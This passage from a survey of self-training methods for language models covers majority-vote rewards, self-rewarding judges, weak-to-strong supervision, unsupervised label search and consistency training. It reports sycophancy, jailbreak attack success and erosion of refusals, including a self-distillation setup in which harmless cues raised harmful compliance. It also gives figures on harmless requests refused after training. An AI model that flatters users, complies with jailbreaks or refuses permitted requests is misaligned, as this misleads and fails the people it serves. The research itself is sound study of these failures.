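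This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The 74 percent figure is an average, and the rate may vary widely between prompts. Refusals could have spread from prompts where most responses were already refusals.

This safeguard would often be absent for sycophancy. If the professor asks whether his sum is right, the flattering replies can all end in "yes" and the frank ones in "no". Neither group's votes are split between different answers, so the majority vote favours whichever behaviour is more common.

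Training on ordinary instructions had the opposite effect to training on jailbreaks, raising unsafe compliance in all five models by 2 to 16 points, even though every model initially refused most of the test prompts. Training on mathematics alone lowered unsafe compliance on the same prompts by up to three points or left it level. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models became more willing to follow instructions in general. If so, a behaviour that was in the majority on harmless prompts spread to harmful ones, where it was in the minority. A developer could not have detected the problem by checking the vote on each training prompt.

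### The cost in mathematics

The added jailbreaks also interfered with the improvement in mathematics that the training was meant to produce. The next table gives accuracy on the mathematics problems, in percent. The runs with jailbreaks lasted longer so that every model trained on about the same amount of mathematics.

| Model | Before | Mathematics alone | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama artifacts |
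|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Every mixture that included ordinary instructions did worse than mathematics alone, by 0.4 to 14.6 points. The Llama models ended below their starting accuracy in eight of nine cases. In the training logs, Khattar and colleagues found models reusing stock phrases for unrelated problems. Llama 3.2 1B often wrote, "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0."

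Some of the apparent safety gains in the Llama models may therefore reflect damage, because a model that produces stock phrases gives few harmful answers. Such damage doesn't explain why attack success fell from 74 percent to zero in Qwen2.5 0.5B, which kept most of its improvement in mathematics. But the researchers measured only attack success and mathematical accuracy, so a model that had also begun to refuse harmless requests would have looked equally safe.

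One simple filter gave no reward when the majority label was not a number. In Qwen2.5 0.5B with JailbreakV-28k, the filter removed the drop in attack success and the loss of accuracy. It works because the developer knows what kind of answer a mathematics problem should have, but no such format distinguishes a good reply from a flattering one when the user wants advice or an opinion.

### Early votes decide the outcome

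Training on majority votes tends to settle a model's answer to each question early and permanently. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as locked in once its probability reached 95 percent. In the runs that they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked-in answers changed afterwards.

When two answers start close together, luck in the first few votes decides which one wins. An answer with 52 percent of the samples wins a 64-sample vote only about 58 percent of the time, but each win makes the next one more likely. Hwang and colleagues derived the odds for the simplest case, in which every answer has its own adjustable logit. The runner-up wins with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

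g / (σ√η),

where g is the initial gap between the two leading logits, η is the effective step size, and σ measures the noise in the votes. In one of their examples the runner-up wins 30 percent of the time. With steps a quarter as large, the formula gives about 15 percent. Smaller steps therefore make the outcome follow the model's starting preference more closely, whether or not that preference is right.

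In real networks, the answers share parameters, so pushing down the unpopular answers can also pull down one of the two leaders more than the other. The answer that starts slightly ahead can therefore be the likely loser. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling before training and used it to forecast the winners more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Questions also affect one another. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), which studies how many questions can collapse together, reports that the couplings change during training and that forecasts based on the starting network tend to underestimate the risk.

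Lock-in can make a model worse at many problems without lowering its average score. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual mathematics problems through training. The models learned to solve 0.7 percent of the problems from scratch and got worse at 21.6 percent that they could solve before. Llama 3.2 3B's score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent even though the model got worse at 54 percent of the problems. On the problems it ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58 percent of the votes early in training and almost none in the last third.

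To address this, Lin and colleagues lower the rewards while a question's majority answer keeps changing, skip some updates once a contested question has settled, and give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. These changes raised average accuracy by two to five points over plain TTRL. They would not reward a rare correction, because a frank reply that appears in 2 percent of samples gets only about one of 64 votes and would need 16. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an outside check to weight the votes, after finding that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

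### When wrong votes still help

Wilson and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same kind of reward. As explained earlier, one wrong majority does little harm if the errors on other prompts point in different directions. They checked this on problems the model had not trained on. Of 66 hard problems where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps of majority-vote training, about three times as many as repeated sampling would change by chance.

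They also compared random errors with systematic ones. When they flipped about 20 percent of the true labels at random, the expected update pointed in the same direction as with the true labels (a cosine of 1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). They then flipped the same share systematically, marking the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The cosine fell to 0.29, and it was slightly negative when 31 percent were flipped this way.

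Differences in how the groups chose training problems probably explain much of the conflict with Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small fixed set, so an early wrong majority answer could be reinforced many times. Wilson and colleagues used fresh problems at each step, and they expect majority rewards to fail when the same prompts are reused. The choice of model also matters. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems.

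Training on true labels still worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, the majority answer among 64 samples was correct on 84.5 percent of MATH-500 problems with true labels and 77.2 percent with majority votes, up from 74.7 percent at the start. Wilson and colleagues expect the gap to be largest for errors that recur across many prompts, such as common misconceptions. Unsafe compliance may be such an error, because whole collections of held-out jailbreaks shifted together in Khattar and colleagues' experiments.

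### Models that score their own answers

Voting requires answers short enough to compare. For open-ended replies, a developer can have the model judge its own answers instead. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the usual loop for reasoning tasks. The current model writes several answers, judges which are better, and trains on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. The new model then repeats the process, so each round continues from the last, as in the DPO runs where Roe and colleagues saw traits grow.

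The reward can be agreement itself. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for this kind of training, an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. If training multiplies each probability by e^(βr), as in the covariance rule, the new probability is proportional to

(old probability)^(1 + β).

With β = 1 and only two possible replies, one round of training raises a model's rate of flattery from 70 to 84 percent. A frank reply with a starting probability of 2 percent falls to 0.04 percent. Real replies vary in wording and length, and every extra token lowers the log-probability, so a short stock reply might score higher than a more common behaviour that the model phrases in many ways. Refusals could gain from this, as they did in the votes.

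Self-rewarding can also stall. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the preferred and rejected answers become more alike until DPO has almost nothing to learn from. The paper restores the contrast by taking the rejected answers from the original model. Roe and colleagues also took rejected answers from the original model, and their continual DPO amplified lucky and bliss, so a developer who adopts this remedy should also check whether unwanted traits are growing.

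Training a model on its own judgements can make it approve more of its answers without making them more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed, and rewarded answers that the model itself judged correct. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent. Telling the judge to recompute the problem hardly helped, as it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit to its own answer first reduced that to 1.2 percent, and using this stricter judge for the reward prevented the inflated acceptance rate.

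Zhou's judge usually judged answers correctly after solving the problem itself, so its main fault was deferring to the answer it was shown. Sycophantic models that reject an incorrect sum until a professor endorses it have a similar fault. Such a model would be a poor judge of its own flattery unless it first had to answer without seeing the user's opinion.

### Safety in self-improving systems

Several groups have measured refusals in models that improve themselves on mathematics, code or computer tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after such training, including with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model both invents coding tasks and learns to solve them. Every model trained on self-generated data became less safe, and safety declined gradually in the two that the researchers followed over 200 steps. A computer-using agent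 that chose its own curriculum stopped refusing harmful instructions that it had refused before. Without retraining, a 480-billion-parameter coding model went from refusing 99.4 percent of harmful coding requests to refusing 54.4 percent once its prompt included strategies distilled from its own past work.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, ran Absolute Zero and a second method on three small chat models. Refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 96–99 percent to about 70–75 percent over 500 steps, with most of the loss in the first 200. If self-training always reinforced the dominant behaviour, refusal rates should have stayed high, because the models refused almost everything at the start. The training tasks rarely called for refusal, so it presumably weakened through disuse while training on other skills changed the shared parameters.

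These declines seem to conflict with Khattar and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics alone left attack success almost unchanged. But Liu and colleagues trained on about eight times as many prompts, and they counted refusals of direct requests, while Khattar and colleagues counted harmful answers to jailbreaks. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues compared self-trained models with models trained on similar tasks from an outside source, so neither study isolated the effect of self-training.

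To protect a model's refusals, Liu and colleagues identified the internal features that cause them, less than 2 percent of the total, and penalised changes to those features during training. They report that this preserved safety much better than adding a safety reward did, with little loss of capability. The method deliberately preserves some of the model's existing tendencies, which is useful when the developer has first checked that they are worth keeping.

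The largest change occurred in models trained on their own refusals. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) gave a model one of 20 harmful prompts with a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", and trained it to give the same reply without the cue. The updated model then produced the next reply. At first the models answered all 20 prompts safely. After repeated rounds, compliance on a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26 to 94 percent in Phi-4 14B and from 31 to 97 percent in Qwen3 14B. These figures are closer to a worst case than a typical result, because the researchers excluded models that produced gibberish and then reported the point in training with the highest misalignment on validation prompts.

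In one control, self-training with the cue "Do not help with my request" did not make the models less safe, so self-training on harmful prompts is not enough by itself to reduce safety. In another, adding the harmless cues to the original model's prompts did not raise compliance, so the cues' initial effect alone does not explain the final result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that a harmless cue slightly shifts the first few tokens of a reply and that later rounds of training magnify the shift, but they have not established this.

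The effect was stronger in larger models, and compliance in Qwen3 32B rose by 64 points. It also appeared when a simulated user praised the model for refusing. Harmless prompts selected by their gradients raised Qwen3 14B's compliance from 31 to 83 percent, but randomly chosen harmless prompts did not produce the effect.

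## Trusting the model's judgement over weak or missing labels

Outside labels can correct a model, but they can also teach it bad habits. If labellers prefer flattering replies, or mark a false sum as right because a professor wrote it, a model trained to match them learns to flatter. A method that favours the model's own judgement over these labels might make it less sycophantic. Researchers have developed several such methods, mainly because they expect future models to do work that people can't check reliably.

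### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for fallible human labellers. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, set the ceiling. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

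(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student's accuracy is 75 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly also scores 60 percent, so it recovers none of the gap.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old. On 22 language tasks, recast as yes-or-no questions, students almost always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already represents such tasks after pretraining, so it only needs the weak labels to identify the task. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

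Students still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned these errors, sometimes well before the end of the first pass through the data.

### The confidence loss

To reduce this copying, Burns and colleagues trained the student towards a mixture of the weak label and its own answer:

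target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer.

The student's own answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight on this answer, α, starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore starts learning the task from the weak labels before its own answers gain influence.

The table applies this formula to the question "Is the professor's sum right?" and shows the probability of "yes" that the model is trained towards. It assumes the label is a firm yes or no.

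| Student's own answer | Label | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes (mistaken) | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Yes | No (correct) | 0% | 50% | 75% |

The confidence loss protects the student's correct answer from a wrong label in the first row, but in the second row it protects a flattering answer from correction. If the student still answers "yes" when α reaches 0.75, further training on that example alone would entrench the flattery, leaving the student endorsing the sum three times in four however long the training lasted.

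The confidence loss helped most when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, raising the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. It made small students slightly worse, and helped little or did harm when the student was not much larger than its supervisor.

The method is also hard to apply beyond simple classification. In each batch, Burns and colleagues counted exactly half of the student's answers as "yes", which stops the student from giving the same answer to everything. This requires a short list of possible answers and some idea of how common each should be. On chess puzzles, a chain of increasingly large students, each supervising the next, worked best. For the reward models behind ChatGPT, plain training on weak labels recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Training the student first on the text of the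 replies, without their ratings, helped most, adding 10 to 20 percentage points.

In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues also tried the (1 − p^a)/a loss, which gives less weight to labels that the model finds improbable, but it did no better than the ordinary loss. Reducing these labels' weight was apparently not enough, and the gain came from training the student towards its own answers.

### When the label is in the prompt

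One of their experiments comes close to training a model on labels that reward flattery. They added the weak label to every prompt as the user's opinion, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" A student could then match every label by agreeing with the user.

Almost all the benefit disappeared. Ordinary training recovered an average of 0.2 percent of the gap and the confidence loss recovered 4.6 percent, compared with roughly 20 and 80 percent without the added sentence. The confidence loss probably failed because the student learned to repeat the user's opinion early in training, when the weak labels had the most influence, and the loss then reinforced that repetition as if it were the student's own answer. The loss did help on a few tasks, and the results varied widely.

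As in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, systematic errors were worse than random ones. In a simpler test, a student became much more accurate than its training labels when their mistakes were random, but hardly improved on them when it could easily predict the mistakes. Labellers who favour agreeable replies make a predictable mistake, so a capable student may learn it quickly.

### Harmlessness labels

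*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on safety data. Small GPT-2 models learned to judge which of two replies was less harmful, using labels from even smaller ones. The confidence loss brought a modest improvement.

Their main proposal was to reverse the loss. The usual loss measures how badly the student's probabilities fit the supervisor's, and the reverse version swaps the two. If the student gives one reply a probability f and the supervisor gives it w, differentiating the losses shows how strongly each pushes the student's logit towards the label:

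ordinary: f − w

reverse: f(1 − f) × (log-odds of f − log-odds of w)

When the student gives an answer 98 percent probability and the supervisor gives it 20 percent, the ordinary loss pushes the student with a strength of 0.78 and the reverse loss with a strength of 0.10. If the student is instead at 50 percent and the supervisor is still at 20, the strengths are 0.30 and 0.35. The reverse loss therefore teaches an undecided student about as fast as the ordinary loss does but moves its confident judgements much less, so it is a form of hard-example down-weighting.

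The reverse loss beat the ordinary version in all 12 comparisons of GPT-2 models on harmlessness and helpfulness data. This is evidence that favouring agreement can improve judgements about safety when the labels are unreliable. But the models tested were judging replies rather than writing them as an assistant does. Yao and colleagues also warn that the reverse loss may amplify the supervisor's biases, because it concentrates on the answers the supervisor is most confident in.

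They prove that a student trained with the reverse loss will beat its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and that the student's existing features can express the right answers. If the student lacks such features, the proof doesn't guarantee that its disagreements are improvements.

### Trusting the model only where it knows the answer

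The confidence loss uses the student's own answers on every question. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) first trained the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using a separate science dataset with true labels. If the predicted chance was above 80 percent, they used the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise they kept the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

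The table gives the percentage of the performance gap that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student recovered on three question-answering datasets.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Weak labels only | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
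| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

The negative figure means the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor (62.2 against 64.9 percent). The selective method did best in every row. With the Qwen supervisor, removing the prediction step cut the share recovered on CosmosQA from 44.6 to 21.1 percent, so knowing when to trust the student accounted for most of the gain there.

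The classifier's predictions transferred well to another science dataset but failed on school mathematics. It scored 48 percent there at separating questions the student could answer from those it couldn't, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. So a developer would need to check the classifier on the behaviour in question. Even a reliable classifier could let a flattering label through if the developer got the model's own answer using the full prompt, including the user's opinion.

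### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with weak labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set is

α × Σ log P(label | its example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

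where α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is needed because a set that labels everything "true" is also easy to predict. It uses simple rules, for example that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right, or that if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A.

The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
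2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading those already labelled.
3. Resolve any contradictions in the way that gives the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, revisiting earlier labels, then fine-tune the model on the result.

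Wen and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on other labels. The table shows test accuracy in percent. In the first three tasks, the model judges whether an answer avoids a common misconception, whether a mathematical solution is right, and which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. In the last, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
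|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 |
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 |
| Alpaca replies | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human rater each) | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 |

ICM nearly matched correct labels on three tasks and beat ordinary human ratings on the fourth. Human annotators got only 60 percent of the test pairs right on the blog task, which shows why a developer might prefer a model's judgement. The TruthfulQA result used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and an 8-billion-parameter one fell further short of correct labels. TruthfulQA also involves no pressure from a user.

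ICM's errors also seem less harmful than random ones. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were as inaccurate as ICM's, and models did worse with the corrupted labels than with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

They then used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the assistant. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The safety result is encouraging for refusals, but they did not test sycophancy separately, and a reward model that gave flattery high scores would not penalise it. On average, human labels for the same 5,000 pairs produced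 a more accurate Sonnet reward model than the ICM labels did.

### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and built pairs in which only one poem did. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem.

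A developer's rules can be just as arbitrary relative to the model's own judgements. If a company wants its assistant to refuse a kind of request that most people consider harmless, searching those judgements will not reveal the rule.

Flattery poses the opposite problem, because the model may find it too easy to predict. Suppose 100 examples each contain a claim and a user's opinion of it. After reading the other examples, the model predicts each label with 80 percent probability if the labels follow the truth and 95 percent if they follow the user's opinion. The total log-probability is then higher for the flattering labels by 100 × log(0.95/0.80), or about 17. This favours them by odds of about 29 million to 1, even though the difference on each example is modest. The rules against contradictions don't help if the user never endorses two conflicting answers.

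### Why coherence can work

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of such methods. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as their total log-probability when the model produces them one after another, conditioning each on the earlier ones. ICM is a close variant that predicts each answer from all the others.

Coherence can favour answers that the model would not choose individually. In one of their examples, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers (35 percent) and ketchup on fries (35 percent), but only 17.5 percent choose that combination. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise on both, which a majority vote on each question would miss.

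Measured in bits, the negative of coherence, −χ, is the length of the shortest description of the answers under the model's prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that with N correctly labelled examples, the difference between a set's accuracy on those examples and its overall accuracy is at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 50 bits to describe has an overall accuracy within 23 points of its measured accuracy. For one that takes 500 bits, the margin is 71 points, which is nearly useless.

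The guarantee is therefore strongest when the true answers have a short description under the model's prior, and the best prior is the one closest to the process that generates those answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available. This is doubtful for sycophancy, since base models already defer to professors. If a model gives a frank answer a probability of 2 percent, encoding that answer takes 5.6 bits, while encoding the flattering one takes 0.03. Frank answers take fewer bits if earlier answers establish a pattern of frankness, but a search that starts from the model's own tendencies may never find that pattern.

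The theorem also relies on some correct labels. For methods with none, like ICM, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when the search reaches the same result.

### Features more prominent than the truth

Standard benchmarks may make these methods look safer than they are, because truth is usually the most obvious difference between the answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets where truth is not the most obvious difference. In one, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem after reading that a professor had given one of the two answers, which was picked at random.

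They tested two kinds of method on Llama 3.1 models. Bootstrapped prompting has the model label examples, puts those labels into the next prompt and repeats. The other methods fit a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations:

- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in the activations that gives confident and opposite scores to a statement and its denial.
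- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which such pairs differ most.
- An easy-to-hard probe learns from labelled examples of a much simpler task, in this case comparing the sizes of numbers.

| Test | Typical result | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| A professor backs one solution | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy | All methods lost some accuracy |
| One solution has odd punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points | – |
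| One solution is in another tense | Most stayed within 2 points | – |
| Is this political statement factually correct? | Labels followed its political leaning instead | Ensembles of PCA probes |
| Is this comment sexually explicit? | Labels followed toxicity at least about as closely | Bootstrapped prompting |
| Mathematics, all training solutions right | CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data | With all solutions wrong, they did as well or better |
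| Spotting malicious computer commands after training on 99–100% safe ones | No score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Easy-to-hard probe: 0.87 with the 70B model, 0.67 with the 8B |

The first three rows suggest that the damage depends on how much a feature stands out to the model. An expert's opinion misled it far more than punctuation or tense did, although all three were irrelevant to the right answer.

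Another test mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give the solutions very high or very low scores and put the opinions in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50 percent means the method was equally confident about both. No method that used no labels for the task itself reached 60 percent, though some judged the mathematics well. A developer could not rely on such scores to identify the questions where the model's judgement should be trusted.

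Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined up to 256 probes, hoping some would track the truth. The other added the easy labelled task to CCS training, or used it to decide which probes to trust. Both helped on some tests, but not reliably. The study did not include fine-tuning methods, the confidence loss or ICM. It is still relevant to ICM because earlier work found that bootstrapped prompting produces labels about as accurate as ICM's.

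### The right concept has to stand out

The successes and failures of these methods suggest that trusting a model over its labels helps when the model represents the concept the developer wants and that concept is the most prominent one in the data. The model in the poem task did not connect good poems with the sun at all. The Llama models could judge many of the mathematical solutions, but the professor's opinion was a competing concept in the data.

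A sycophantic model often meets only the first half of the condition, because a professor's endorsement may be more prominent to it than the arithmetic. The confidence loss would then preserve the flattering answer, and ICM could label the remaining examples in the same way. Students usually had better judgement than their supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but a model being trained out of a habit has worse judgement than its labeller on the examples meant to correct that habit.

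Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because developers use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against. A developer can still run a small check for sycophancy by collecting a hundred simple claims with known answers, attaching an expert's mistaken opinion to each, and seeing whether the method's labels match the facts or the opinion.

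## Training the model to match its own uninfluenced answers

A model that sides with a mistaken expert often answers correctly when nobody has offered an opinion. Consistency training uses the model's own uninfluenced answers as training targets, so nobody has to write corrections. The model answers a plain question and is then trained to give the same answer when a user's opinion or a manipulative framing is added.

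### From a plain question to a correction

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the best-known version, called BCT. Applied to the professor's sum, it works as follows:

1. The developer asks the model whether 1 + 1 = 956446, with no opinion attached.
2. The model replies "No, 1 + 1 is 2", and the developer saves the reply.
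3. The developer adds a sentence saying that a professor of mathematics endorses the sum.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the saved reply to the longer prompt.

Suppose the model opens with "No" 98 percent of the time on the plain question and 2 percent of the time when the prompt includes the professor. The table applies the earlier gradient weights to that first word.

| Prompt | Probability of "No" | Loss | Weight, ordinary loss | Weight, a = 1 |
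|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| With the professor | 2% | 3.9 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The model assigns the target a high probability in one context and a low probability in the other. Under the ordinary loss, prompts on which the two answers already match have little effect, so training concentrates on those where they differ. Ordinary self-training on the longer prompt would instead sample the flattering reply and reinforce it. At a = 1, the setting DFT uses, the correction gets no more weight than a repetition of what the model already does. Combining BCT with DFT or a probability cutoff would lose much of the benefit.

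Chua and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 10,000 prompts in which a user suggested an answer to a multiple-choice question. They picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right and the model could not succeed by always contradicting the user. They also trained a control model on its own answers to plain questions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt favoured it. For the "Are you sure?" and answer-order tests, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

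| Influence | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly labelled example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight influences not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

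The control shows that fine-tuning on the model's own answers accounts for some of the improvement, and pairing the prompts for most of it. The improvement also extended to influences absent from the training data, but only weakly when the prompt contained a complete faulty argument. Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9 to 61.5 percent, about the same as in the control. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake exactly, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent, so the model had learned to ignore some things it should have followed.

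### Matching outputs or internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested BCT on four of Google's Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced. They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal state while it reads the prompt instead of the words it produces afterwards. If h is the vector of activations at one layer and one token, the loss is the average of

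|h(prompt with the opinion) − h₀(plain prompt)|²,

where h₀ comes from the frozen starting model. The average covers every layer but only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share.

Before training, they tested whether matching activations could work by copying the activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it read the prompt with the opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. That is close to the most one could expect. The model gets 61 percent of plain questions right, so if its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the user's option 13 percent of the time even without seeing the opinion.

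The researchers compared BCT and ACT with two baselines. One fine-tuned the model on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other used DPO, labelling the model's answer to the plain prompt as better than its answer to the prompt with the user's opinion. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer. The second is its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, when the prompt included no opinion.

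| Model | Before | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
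| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT reduced sycophancy in all five models with little or no loss of knowledge. After the same adjustment for accidental agreement, it removed about 45 percent of the avoidable sycophancy in Gemma 3 27B and 30 percent in Gemini. Training Gemini on the older model's answers lowered its general knowledge score by 24 points, which is a strong reason to train a model on its own answers instead.

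DPO made Gemini more sycophantic. This may be because Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so many training pairs probably contained two similar answers. Razin and colleagues had found that training on near-identical pairs could weaken refusals, but Irpan and colleagues did not test whether this explained their result. Their sycophancy test included only wrong suggestions, so it would not have detected a model that had learned to avoid whatever answer the user preferred.

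For unsafe compliance, the training data were harmful requests that each model refused when asked plainly but carried out under a manipulative framing. There were 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table shows results for the two strongest models, in percent, and lower is better in every row. The harmless requests, from the XSTest and WildJailbreak benchmarks, resemble harmful ones. In this experiment, the older model's answers came from the previous Gemma or Gemini generation.

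| Model and test | Before | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: attack success, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 11.2 | 3.5 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: attack success, WildguardTest | 47.2 | 13.9 | 8.1 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: harmless refused, XSTest | 10.5 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: harmless refused, WildJailbreak | 1.9 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 4.8 | 26.9 |
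| Gemma 3 27B: attack success, ClearHarm | 76.4 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B: attack success, WildguardTest | 55.5 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 38.7 | 18.4 |
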